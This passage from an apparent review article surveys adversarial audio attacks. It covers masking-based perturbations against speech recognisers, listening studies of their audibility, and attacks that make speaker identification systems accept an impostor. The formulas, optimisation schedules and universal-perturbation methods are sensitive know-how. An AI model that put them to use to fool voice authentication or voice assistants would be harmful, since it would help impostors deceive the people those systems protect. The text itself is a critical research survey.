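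The perturbation can still exceed the thresholds. A factor of zero stops a bin from contributing further to the perturbation, but it does not reverse a change that is already too loud, and changes in one bin also spill into neighbouring bins.

The timing of the target words also matters. The attacker can choose when each speech sound should occur, because Kaldi can recognise the same sentence at many different speeds. Schönherr and colleagues choose the timing with forced alignment, a standard tool in speech research for finding when the sounds of a known text occur in a recording. They run it on the carrier with the target text, which nobody in the recording speaks, to find the timing that best fits the sounds already there. If the tool finds no alignment, they divide the recording equally among the target's sounds.

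The tests of each addition used 70 sentences read by ten speakers, with 500 optimisation steps per recording. The word error rate here measures how much Kaldi's output differs from the attacker's target text, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

| Version of the attack | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds, equal timing | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
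| Thresholds with λ = 20 dB, equal timing | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Thresholds with λ = 20 dB, forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The hearing thresholds made the perturbation less audible but ruined most of the transcripts. Forced alignment recovered almost half of the lost accuracy and further reduced the amount by which the perturbation exceeded the thresholds, because a target that fits the sounds already in the carrier needs smaller changes.

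The last column averages the excess over all bins, counting bins below the threshold as zero. (The paper's formula has the sign reversed and, taken literally, would add up how far bins fall below the threshold.) The excess in some bins can therefore be much larger than the 5.49 dB average. If a quarter of the bins exceeded their thresholds, their average excess would be 22 dB. A tolerance of 20 dB is also generous, since it allows ten times the amplitude of the threshold.

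Reducing the tolerance λ sharply raised the word error rate. With the same target text for every recording and 500 steps, the rate was 11.07% at λ = 40 dB, 92.69% at 10 dB and 138.21% at 0 dB. (It can exceed 100% because words from the original sentence may appear in the output as insertions.) Even the strictest setting, 0 dB, did not keep the whole perturbation below the thresholds, and the average excess was still 3.05 dB. At λ = 40 dB, increasing the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered the word error rate to 5.00% but raised the excess from 6.53 to 7.54 dB.

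These figures come from a fixed number of steps, and an attacker who continues until the attack works does much better. Schönherr and colleagues paired 100 randomly chosen carriers and targets for each setting, excluded targets with more than six speech sounds per second, and allowed up to 5,000 steps. At λ = 40 dB, Kaldi returned the exact target for 98 of the 100 speech recordings. The attack failed at most nine times in any setting, including λ = 0. In one example from the paper, Kaldi transcribes a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

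The density of the target helps explain the difference. Attacks worked best when the target had about four speech sounds or fewer per second of audio, far below the pace of ordinary speech. An attacker who needs only a short command and can choose a long carrier therefore has a much better chance of success than the word error rates at λ = 0 suggest.

The results also show that the signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to audibility. Among successful examples, the ratio was 21.76 dB at λ = 20 dB and 19.38 dB at λ = 0, so the stricter setting produced noisier recordings. But the average excess over the thresholds was lower at λ = 0, which suggests that the extra energy went where the speech could mask it.

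### Method two: penalise the excess

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that writes the transcript piece by piece and uses a mechanism called attention to decide which part of the recording to draw on next. It is trained without a fixed alignment between sounds and text, so the attack does not need one either. The loss has two parts:

ℓ(x, δ, y) = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

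The first part is Lingvo's ordinary training loss for the target text y. The second, a hinge loss, measures how far the perturbation rises above the masking threshold. For one frame it is

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = (1 / (N/2 + 1)) · Σₖ max( p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0 )

where p_δ is the level of the perturbation, θₓ is the carrier's masking threshold, and N is the frame length of 2,048 samples. The sum runs over 1,025 frequencies. In the earlier example, the 30 dB component adds nothing to the sum at 1,100 Hz, but it adds 15 dB at 800 Hz. Unlike Schönherr's brake, the gradient of this loss pushes an excessive change back down.

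To keep the gradients stable, Qin and colleagues calculate the penalty from powers instead of decibels, which weakens it where the threshold is low. Exceeding a threshold of 40 dB by 10 dB adds 10⁵ − 10⁴ = 90,000 to the penalty. Exceeding a threshold of 5 dB by the same amount adds only about 28, although a listener might notice it just as easily. The penalty therefore does little to make the optimiser remove faint noise from quiet parts of the spectrum.

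Minimising both parts from the start did not work well, because it is hard to fool the network and push a large perturbation under the threshold at the same time. So they split the attack into two stages:

1. For 1,000 steps, the optimiser ignores masking and looks for any perturbation that works, much as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The cap on the largest sample starts at 2,000. At every tenth step, if Lingvo returns the target, the cap shrinks by at least a fifth.
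2. For another 4,000 steps, there is no cap, and the optimiser minimises both losses. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, if the attack works, α grows by a factor of 1.2. Every 50 steps, if the attack fails, α shrinks by a factor of 0.8.

The changing weight makes the optimiser reduce the perturbation's audibility while the attack succeeds and eases that pressure when the attack fails. Checking for failure less often gives the optimiser more steps to make the attack succeed again before the pressure eases.

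Qin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook speech, and gave Lingvo the altered files directly. Each target was about as long as the original sentence. Lingvo returned the exact target every time, while it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error. The 100% success rate measures only the transcripts, not whether the perturbations were inaudible. The hinge loss discourages an excess over the threshold but does not rule it out, and they report no average excess to compare with Schönherr's. They tested audibility with listeners, who found these perturbations much harder to notice than Carlini and Wagner's but sometimes noticed them.

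### Which works better?

Qin and colleagues say that their results cannot be compared directly with Schönherr's because the two teams attacked different recognisers. Qin's perfect score therefore does not show that penalising audible perturbation works better than restricting it. Schönherr's attack uses fewer steps, and 500 of them take under two minutes for a ten-second recording on a six-core processor. But it restricts the perturbation from the first step and uses the same tolerance for every recording, so the optimiser may never reach the target. Qin's attack reaches the target first and then hides as much of the perturbation as each recording allows. This order probably explains part of the high success rate, although neither team tested its effect separately.

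Later researchers have taken up both ideas. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) attacks systems that clean up noisy speech, using tolerances from 0 to 40 dB and a limit on the perturbation's total energy. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) penalizes the excess, as does *E2E-VGuard* (2025), whose perturbation is meant to protect a voice from cloning.

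A third option is to enforce the threshold outright. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked programs that remove background noise from speech. After each step, they scale down every bin that is too loud:

δ(t, k) ← δ(t, k) · min( 1, 10^((θ(t, k) − p_δ(t, k))/20) )

A bin 6 dB over its threshold loses half its amplitude, and a bin below its threshold stays as it is. This worked better in their tests than a variant of Qin and colleagues' method. However, the main attack in these tests was untargeted and only had to make the output unintelligible. A targeted attack, which must make the recogniser return one exact sentence, leaves the optimiser less freedom, so the hard limit might weaken it more.

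### What the masking model leaves out

A perturbation that stays below every threshold can still be audible, because the thresholds come from a simplified model of hearing. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) explains that the usual calculation treats the sound as steady within each frame. Qin's frames last 128 milliseconds at 16 kHz, which is longer than many speech sounds. If a word starts abruptly near the end of a frame, its loud onset raises the threshold for the whole frame, and the perturbation may begin a tenth of a second before the sound meant to hide it.

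A loud sound can also mask quieter sounds that come after it and, for a shorter time, those that come before it. *Dompteur* (2021) notes that the ear needs a moment to recover after a loud sound and misses quiet sounds at the same frequency. Schwarzer and colleagues added masking across time to their thresholds, with the effect fading over 100 milliseconds after a sound and reaching back only 20 milliseconds before it. This lets an attacker make the perturbation louder after loud sounds. When they removed the effect in a test on one speech sample, they had to raise the remaining thresholds by 3.6 dB to do the same damage.

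Playback level also matters, and an attacker who distributes a file does not control it. Qin and colleagues normalize levels so that the carrier's strongest component is 96 dB, and *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020) treats the same figure as a sound pressure level. Few people listen to speech that loudly. Turning the volume down pushes some faint noise below the threshold in quiet but also weakens the masking.

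The size of this effect follows from the formulas for the 1 kHz tone. At 96 dB, the tone gives a threshold of 71 dB at 1,500 Hz, so an attacker can add a component just below 71 dB there. If someone plays the file 30 dB more quietly, the tone drops to 66 dB and the component to about 41 dB. But a 66 dB tone gives a threshold of only 11 dB at 1,500 Hz, so the component is about 30 dB above the threshold. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using a fixed conversion from sample values to sound pressure, so a faint recording is no longer treated as a loud one, but the listener's volume setting remains unknown.

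Checking each frequency separately may also let audible perturbations through. In Qin's frames, the frequencies are 7.8 Hz apart, and a critical band near 1 kHz is about 155 Hz wide, so it contains about 20 of them. If the perturbation reaches the threshold at all 20, their combined power is 13 dB above that of any single one. The ear responds to the band as a whole, so it might hear the perturbation.

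The same thresholds are used for all listeners, even though hearing varies from person to person. *Dompteur* mentions that the range of audible frequencies shrinks with age, and Schwarzer and colleagues found large differences even among 15 audio professionals. Hearing with two ears also matters. If the phase difference between the ears is not the same for the perturbation as for the masker, listeners can detect low-frequency sounds as much as 15 dB below the usual threshold. A single-channel recording does not create this mismatch by itself, but a stereo file with a different perturbation in each channel could. An alternative to improving the formulas is to train a model on listeners' judgments. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) does this for music, with 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips for people to judge.

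### The price of a wider margin

Schwarzer and colleagues dealt with these uncertainties by lowering all thresholds by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude, because listeners in earlier studies could detect perturbations built with the standard thresholds. On the comparison speech sample, Qin's original thresholds allowed the strongest attack but left the most audible traces. When simple limits on amplitude or energy were loose enough for the attack to do as much damage as the full method, the perturbation had energy at frequencies and moments where people notice it. In another comparison, a reduction of only 8 dB left an audible crackle, which disappeared with larger reductions. The attacks on the noise removers still did substantial damage at every setting tested.

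Attacks on speech recognisers may not have much room to work below the threshold of hearing. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked Wav2Vec2, an open-source recogniser from 2020, using a hinge loss to penalise audible perturbations. He started the penalty's weight at zero and raised it whenever the attack produced the target transcript, aiming for 1. Reaching 0.15 took 11.5 hours, compared with one hour for an attack without the penalty, and people still heard the perturbation as noise. The number of steps grew exponentially with the weight, and he stopped long before reaching 1. But his perturbations also had to work in more than 700 simulated rooms at once, which is much harder than fooling a recogniser that receives the file directly, so masking accounts for only part of the difficulty.

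## Do listeners really fail to notice?

A masking threshold is only a prediction about hearing, so researchers have to test it on people. Papers that report such tests use "imperceptible" in three senses. Sometimes it means that the hidden command is unintelligible, so nobody can make out its words, even if the recording hisses. Sometimes it means that the recording is unsuspicious, so a person who hears it alone notices nothing odd. In the strictest sense, it means that the altered recording is indistinguishable from the original, even for a listener who can play both and compare.

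Attackers rarely need an altered recording to be indistinguishable from the original, because the victim usually has no original to compare it with. The setting also affects what sounds odd, since hiss that would stand out in a studio recording is normal on a phone line. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) tests only whether altered recordings are plausible, and calls this a weaker requirement than imperceptibility.

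### Can anyone make out the command?

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people at their university to type what they heard over headphones in a soundproofed chamber. Each person got 21 clips, which they could replay: nine original sentences, nine attacked ones and three that contained only the perturbation. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacked sentences. Both rates are fairly high because the sentences were difficult and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation alone. When the researchers compared the typed answers with the hidden text, the only matching words were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which also occurred in the original sentences.

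The test included only attacks that had succeeded within 500 optimisation steps. The result might not hold for harder targets, which can need more steps, because each step may add noise. But other studies had similar results. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners correctly identified 93.5% of unaltered spoken commands and 92% of attacked ones, and nobody heard the attacker's command. Yakura and Sakuma made the task easier in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) by telling listeners that the clip contained a voice and showing them eight phrases to choose from. Each clip had 25 listeners, so guessing would give about three correct answers. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase.

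In the listening study of *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, one participant caught the word "please" from the hidden sentence "Please open the door". That clip used a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack without masking. Nobody correctly identified a hidden word in the masked clips.

An attack can meet this standard without being quiet, because the perturbation has to shift the recogniser's features but need not resemble speech. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their clips sound like mere noise and are "almost unnoticeable to humans", but noise can be very noticeable even when listeners can't make out any words in it.

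### Does the recording sound suspicious on its own?

About half of the *SirenAttack* participants heard noise in the attacked commands, with 38.5% finding them a little noisy and 10.5% noisy. Few of them thought the noise came from the recordings themselves, so people can hear a perturbation without suspecting the file.

Qin and colleagues ran the best-known test of masked attacks, with 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Everyone else took one of three versions of the test, each with 20 questions, and could replay the clips as often as they liked. The clips came from 100 randomly chosen recordings, and for each one the researchers had made a masked attack and a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same target sentence.

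In the first version, people heard one clip at a time and said whether it had any background noise, such as static, echoes or people talking. They reported noise in 19% of the original clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the masked clips sounded as clean as the originals. If the 77 remaining participants were split evenly between the versions, and the clips evenly between the three types, each percentage is based on about 170 answers, and a test of that size could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points.

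Listeners' answers also depend on what other clips they hear. Qin and colleagues repeated the study with perturbations built to survive the echoes of simulated rooms. These perturbations have to be much louder. This time listeners reported noise in only 6% of the original clips, probably because the attacks gave them something obviously noisy to compare with. They heard noise in all of the room attacks without masking and in 83% of those with masking, so masking helped but didn't make the recordings pass as clean.

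Masked attacks don't always sound clean, even when they aren't designed to work when played in a room. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers judged whether clips were clean or had "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations". They called 82% of the originals clean, but only 36% of the masked attacks and 14% of the unmasked ones. Of the attacks that combined masking with training for simulated rooms, they called 6% clean.

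Several differences could explain why these masked attacks did so much worse than Qin's. Listeners were asked a question that mentioned manipulations, while Qin and colleagues did not tell participants what the study was about. The attacks targeted a different recogniser, and the masking model treated some sounds as noise-like maskers, which permits a louder perturbation than Qin's more conservative thresholds. There were also only two clips of each type, so each percentage rests on about 50 answers. Together, the two studies suggest that masking can keep an attack from sounding suspicious but does not always do so.

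### Can people tell it from the original?

In the second version of Qin's test, people heard two clips, knew that one was a modified copy of the other, and chose the one that sounded more natural. They preferred the original to the Carlini-Wagner attack 82% of the time, and the masked attack to the Carlini-Wagner attack 83%. But they also preferred the original to the masked attack 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

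A simple model helps to interpret these figures. If listeners hear the difference in a share d of the pairs and guess in the rest, the share of correct choices is

d + (1 − d)/2

A result of 66% means listeners would have heard a difference in about a third of the pairs (d = 0.32). For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they would have heard one in about two thirds (d = 0.64).

In the third version, listeners judged whether two clips were identical or differed in any way. They answered "identical" for 85% of truly identical pairs, 76% of pairs containing an original and its masked attack, and 24% of pairs containing an original and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gap between 85% and 76% looks small next to the preference result, but a listener with only a faint impression of a difference can still answer "identical", whereas a forced choice brings that impression out. Practice helped slightly, as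 listeners did about 3% better in the second half of the test.

When the attacks were designed to work in rooms and did not use masking, listeners picked out the original 97% of the time and judged the clips different from the originals 95% of the time. With masking, these rates were 89% and 71%.

Schönherr and colleagues used another method, MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), which audio engineers use to rate sound quality. The listener hears the original, then rates several versions of it from 0 to 100, where anything above 80 is "excellent". One version, the hidden reference, is the original again, unlabelled, and a careful listener should rate it near 100. Another, the anchor, is deliberately bad. Schönherr and colleagues used an attack without masking as the anchor, and also had listeners rate masked attacks with tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB.

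Thirty people rated nine sets of clips over headphones in the soundproofed chamber. The researchers excluded three for often marking down the hidden reference or giving the anchor a near-perfect score. The others almost always gave the hidden reference 100 points and rated the anchor lowest in every set. The masked attacks scored significantly better than the anchor but usually worse than the original. They often scored above 80 and close to the original in only one set, a recording of birds.

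Schönherr and colleagues describe the attacked audio in their abstract as "barely distinguishable from the original signal". The ratings support that for the one bird recording, but for speech they show an audible loss of quality, which masking reduced. Schönherr and colleagues point out that victims, unlike the listeners in their test, would not have the original to compare. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) adds that MUSHRA is mainly for intermediate quality and that separate tests exist for small impairments. MUSHRA may therefore be too coarse to show that a very faint perturbation is inaudible, but it did reveal an audible difference for speech.

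In an ABX test, as in the Houdini experiment, listeners decide which of two clips a third one matches. This method is better suited to detecting faint differences. Schwarzer and colleagues gave 12 pairs of five-second clips to 15 audio and multimedia researchers, who were right 59% of the time. This was not significantly above 50% in a test that allowed for differences between both listeners and clips, though Schwarzer and colleagues say that a less cautious test might have found a significant result. If listeners were always right when they heard a difference and guessed otherwise, 59% would mean that they heard one in 18% of the pairs. These attacks had an advantage, because they used thresholds at least 12 dB below the standard ones and only had to make a noise remover's output unintelligible.

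### Which attack met which standard?

| Attack | Command unintelligible? | Unsuspicious alone? | Indistinguishable from the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Almost always | No: noise reported in 66% of clips | No: judged identical in 24% of pairs |
| Schönherr and colleagues, masked | Yes | Not tested | No: usually rated below the original |
| Qin and colleagues, masked | Not tested | Yes, within the precision of the test | No: original preferred in 66% of pairs |
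| Qin and colleagues, masked and built for rooms | Not tested | No: noise reported in 83% of clips | No: original identified in 89% of pairs |
| *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, masked | Yes | No: 36% judged clean, against 82% of originals | No: original identified in 80% of pairs |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, noise removers | No hidden command | Not tested | Nearly: 59% correct, against 50% for guessing |

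In these tests, listeners could distinguish all the targeted attacks on speech recognisers from the original audio. Qin's masked attack was the hardest to distinguish, and its result for clips heard alone is the best evidence that such an attack is imperceptible in practice.

Most of the listeners were online workers or people close to the researchers, and their equipment varied. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* argues that claims of imperceptibility need soundproofed rooms and controlled headphones. Equipment made little difference in the MUSHRA listening test reported in *Dompteur*, which had 355 online participants. The clip explained 82.0% of the variation in the speech ratings, and adding device type raised this only to 82.1%. But many of those perturbations were loud, and poor loudspeakers or a noisy room are more likely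 to hide faint perturbations.

*Beyond L_p clipping* (2021) asked 100 online participants whether its attack or Carlini and Wagner's was noisier. A study that only compares two attacks can show which is less noisy, but listeners might still easily hear both.

### Can a formula replace the listeners?

Listening tests are slow, so many papers rely on objective measures instead. The simplest is the signal-to-noise ratio, which ignores when and at which frequencies the perturbation occurs. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, the unmasked attack averaged 22.74 dB and the masked one 7.06 dB. The masked perturbation therefore had about 37 times as much power relative to the speech. Yet listeners ranked the masked version best of four attacks, with an average rank of 1.18 against 2.58 for the unmasked one. (The paper's abstract says that masking improved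 the signal-to-noise ratio, but its own results show the reverse.)

Perturbations with the same signal-to-noise ratio can also sound different. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared adversarial perturbations with white noise of the same energy. Its 20 listeners consistently rated the adversarial versions better, especially at higher levels.

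Carlini and Wagner's comparison of peak amplitudes has the same weakness. Vadillo and Santana tested this measure and other common ones on one-second spoken commands. They used universal perturbations, each meant to work on any recording of a given command, because these need to be louder than perturbations made for one recording. The measures did not reliably predict how similar the clips sounded to 18 listeners. In their journal version (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022), they reached the same conclusion with 36 listeners.

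Their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, says that researchers usually treat a peak level below −32 dB as acceptable, but perturbations at −35 dB are still easy to hear in its examples. The pair developed a measure that accounts for where in a recording a perturbation is easiest to detect. On this measure, the −35 dB example scores −8 dB and a −30 dB example scores −13 dB, so the two measures rank the two examples in opposite order. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that different types of sound will probably need different measures.

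PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts the mean opinion score, the average rating that listeners would give a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) explains that the program aligns the original and altered recordings in time and level, converts both into a representation based on hearing, and adds up the differences to calculate the score. PESQ was designed for telephone networks, and researchers still use it widely, although its successor, POLQA, replaced it as the international standard in 2011.

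PESQ can reveal noise that seems harmless by other measures. The attacks in *TransferBreaker* (2026) have a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, so the perturbation has only a five-hundredth of the speech's power. They also score 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, but STOI measures how intelligible the speech remains, so a high score is compatible with noise that everyone can hear. Their PESQ score is only 3.0 on a version of the scale that ends at 4.5, mainly because of a steady hiss between words.

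The best evidence that PESQ agrees with listeners on adversarial audio comes from *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), in which 14 people each rated 80 clips, including originals, attacked speech and speech with random noise. Their ratings correlated with PESQ at 0.90 for single clips and 0.96 for averages over each type of clip. But a measure that separates good clips from bad ones may still miss an audible flaw in a nearly perfect clip. PESQ can also fail badly when a system is optimised for it. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* describes the PESQetarian, a speech-cleaning model that gets high PESQ scores but very poor ratings from listeners.

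Newer measures are neural networks trained on people's judgements. *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020) trained one on listeners' answers about whether they could hear any difference between two clips, which is close to what an attacker needs to know. The network matched opinion scores better than PESQ did, but it was trained only on speech. *FoolHD* (2020), an attack on speaker identification, reports a measure of this kind along with PESQ.

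Other learned measures, such as UTMOS and DNSMOS, conveniently rate a recording without needing the original, but an attacker can fool them much as they would fool a speech recogniser. *Attacking UTMOS* produced badly degraded speech that kept its UTMOS score. *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (2026) raised DNSMOS scores with changes of at most 1% of the full amplitude range, while the quality measures it had not attacked stayed the same. It advised the organisers of a speech-processing competition to drop DNSMOS from the official ranking or replace it. Schwarzer and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident when they tried to use learned measures as the attack's objective. The optimiser found noise that fooled the measure instead of making the speech unintelligible.

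Some recent papers still argue for imperceptibility on weaker evidence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.97 between the spectrograms of one clip before and after the attack. This means the overall pattern of the speech survived, but a listener could still hear noise or a change in the voice.

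## How are speaker identification systems fooled?

To make a speech recogniser return a particular sentence, an attacker has to control every letter of it. A speaker identification system gives one answer for the whole recording, so attacking it requires neither CTC loss nor a plan for when each sound should occur.

### From a recording to a name

Much of this research attacks the x-vector network, which Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*. It starts from the kind of features that speech recognisers use, with 30 numbers for each 25-millisecond frame. A neural network converts each frame, together with its neighbours, into a vector hₜ. A pooling layer then calculates the mean and standard deviation of these vectors over all T frames:

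μ = (1/T) · Σₜ hₜ

σ = √( (1/T) · Σₜ hₜ² − μ² )

Further layers turn μ and σ into the speaker embedding, which has the same length for a two-second recording as for a two-minute one.

The system compares the embedding with those it stored when people enrolled. A common score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

s(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The x-vector system instead uses a statistical model called PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis) to estimate how probable each enrolled speaker is.

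A verification system accepts the claimed identity if the score reaches a threshold θ. A low threshold lets in more impostors, and a high one rejects more genuine users. Researchers often describe a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

The pooling layer is why the attacker needs no alignment. Reordering the vectors hₜ doesn't change their mean or standard deviation, so the embedding contains almost no information about when a sound occurred. Small changes in many frames add up, and frames where the perturbation has more effect can make up for those where it has little.

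### What the attacker optimises

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a loss for each kind of system. S(i) is the recording's score for enrolled speaker i, and t is the target.

| System | Decision | Loss for target t |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, always names someone | Highest score wins | max_{i≠t} S(i) − S(t) |
| Verification | Accept if S(t) ≥ θ | θ − S(t) |
| Identification, may reject | Highest score wins if it is at least θ | max( θ, max_{i≠t} S(i) ) − S(t) |

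Suppose an outsider's recording scores 0.62 for Anna and 0.55 for Ben, and the threshold is 0.70. To pass as Ben in a system that always names someone, the attacker has to close the 0.07 gap between Ben's score and Anna's. In the other two systems, Ben's score has to reach the threshold, which is 0.15 away. An untargeted attack on identification uses the true speaker's score minus the highest score among the other speakers.

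Unlike CTC loss, these losses reach zero when the attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues let the loss fall further, to −κ, where κ is a safety margin chosen by the attacker. With κ = 0.05, the optimiser would continue until Ben's score reached 0.75. This margin helps if playback or a different model later lowers the score.

Lan and colleagues date the first successful attack on a speaker recognition system to 2018, when Kreuk and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. In the tests for *FoolHD*, this method made an identification network misidentify the speaker in 63.6% of recordings. Taking ten smaller steps and recomputing the gradient for each raised this to 100%.

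### Masking instead of a cap

In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Wang, Guo and Xie adapted Qin and colleagues' two-stage attack to speaker identification. They attacked an x-vector network trained on Aishell-1, a collection of Mandarin speech from 400 people. They took 100 recordings from each of 20 speakers and chose 20 other people as targets. Both groups were half men and half women.

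The first stage took 3,000 steps and used a shrinking cap on the perturbation's largest sample. The second took 1,000 steps and used the masking penalty. With the capped perturbations, the network misidentified the speaker as the target in 71.3% to 73.8% of cases, depending on the genders of the two speakers. With masking, the rate was 93.8% to 98.5%.

This comparison favours masking, because the masked attack started from the capped result and had 1,000 more steps. The shrinking cap may also have left many of the earlier perturbations too small to work. But the results show that an attacker can switch to masking without lowering the success rate. Masking also worked in VMask, which *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes as effective against both commercial and open-source systems.

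Thirty people compared the capped and masked versions of 20 recordings and judged which was closer to the original. They chose the masked version 68.67% of the time and the capped version 11.33% of the time, and had no preference 20% of the time. The capped version scored slightly better on signal-to-noise ratio and PESQ, so here too the objective measures did not match listeners' judgments.

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that listeners cannot distinguish the altered recordings from the originals. Their test doesn't show this, because it only compares one attack with another.

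### FoolHD and its spectral loss

*FoolHD* uses a neural network to produce the altered recording. The idea comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files. The network is an autoencoder, whose encoder converts the recording's spectrum into an internal representation and whose decoder combines this with the original spectrum to produce a new one.

The spectrum comes from the modified discrete cosine transform, which describes each frame using only real numbers. Earlier steganography methods processed the magnitudes and phases of a Fourier transform separately, so converting the result back into sound introduced errors.

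The autoencoder has to fool the identification network while keeping the sound similar. Its perceptual loss compares the spectral features of the original, fₜ, with those of the altered recording, f′ₜ, in each frame:

L_P = Σₜ ( 1 − cos(fₜ, f′ₜ) )

The cosine depends on the pattern of the features rather than their overall size, so a difference in energy alone adds little to the loss. The other part of the loss has the same form as in the table above and uses the identification network's scores before they are converted to probabilities. The optimiser runs for 500 steps in an untargeted attack and 1,000 in a targeted one. It keeps the version with the lowest perceptual loss among those that fool the network.

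The tests used an x-vector network to identify which of 250 people was speaking. Half of the speakers were women, and all came from VoxCeleb, a large collection of speech. The network identified the speaker in 98.3% of the original four-second clips. The untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of 2,500 clips, with an average PESQ of 4.37, and the targeted attack reached 99.2% with a PESQ of 4.30, both close to the top of the PESQ scale. The network uses the same kind of features as the perceptual loss, so its decision apparently changes even when the pattern of its input barely does.

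The perceptual loss clearly matters, because when the researchers replaced it with the average squared difference between samples, the attack still worked but PESQ fell to 1.44. It is less clear how much FoolHD improves on a simpler attack with ten gradient steps. The simpler attack had a PESQ of 3.36, a full point lower than FoolHD. But on a learned measure of audible difference, where random noise scores about 5, FoolHD averaged 0.97 and the ten-step attack 1.05, a small gap compared with the variation between clips. The researchers did not run a listening test to find out which measure was right.

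Wang's and FoolHD's networks chose among people whose voices were in their training data. A deployed system has to recognise people who enrol after training, which it does by comparing embeddings. Neither result directly shows how well the attack would work on such a system, and FoolHD leaves verification to future work.

### Removing the work for each recording

The attacks described so far require a new optimisation for every recording, which rules out live speech. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, avoided this by training a small network in advance to add a perturbation to any recording in one pass. The network ran more than 20 times faster than real time on an ordinary processor.

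The attacks were tested on SincNet, which takes the waveform as input, learns its own frequency filters, and here had to choose among 462 speakers. The untargeted attack made SincNet misidentify the speaker in 99.2% of sentences, with a PESQ of 4.20. Targeted attacks were much less reliable. Their success rate averaged 72.1% over five target speakers and ranged from 57.6% to 91.4%.

During training, Li and colleagues also penalised changes in the output of a separate network that recognised speech sounds. This raised the untargeted success rate from 96.5% to 99.2% and PESQ from 3.72 to 4.20. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 57.2 dB, but its formula squares the power ratio before converting it to decibels. By the usual definition, the ratio is 28.6 dB.

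A universal perturbation is even faster, because the attacker can compute the sound beforehand and play it while someone speaks. Xie and colleagues optimised a one-second sound over many recordings by different people, then repeated it to match the length of each recording. The pooling layer probably helps this attack, because a sound that pushes the embedding towards the target can do so anywhere in the recording.

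Xie and colleagues attacked an x-vector system with 109 enrolled English speakers. They computed one perturbation for each target speaker and added it to other people's speech. At a peak level of −18.84 dB, or about 11% of the speech's peak amplitude, the system identified the speech as the target's 99.95% of the time on average. At −33.96 dB, or 2%, the average success rate was 83.82%, and the rate for the hardest target was 53.32%. They call these levels almost imperceptible but did not test them on listeners.

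Adding the perturbation took 0.015 seconds, compared with at least 15 seconds to compute one for a single recording. (The paper calls this a hundredfold speedup, although its own figures give a factor of a thousand.)

Their "over-the-air" results come from a simulated room, five metres by five and three metres high. The louder perturbation succeeded only 1.33% of the time when they optimised it without accounting for the room. It succeeded 90.19% of the time at 20 new loudspeaker and microphone positions after they included echoes from 100 other simulated positions in the optimisation.

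### A real room and a live speaker

In *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attacked a more demanding system in a real room. Like some banking and payment apps, their system asked the user to read an unpredictable text, such as random numbers. It then checked that the voice matched, the words were right and the sound was not a replayed recording. Playing an adversarial recording made in advance would risk failing the last two checks.

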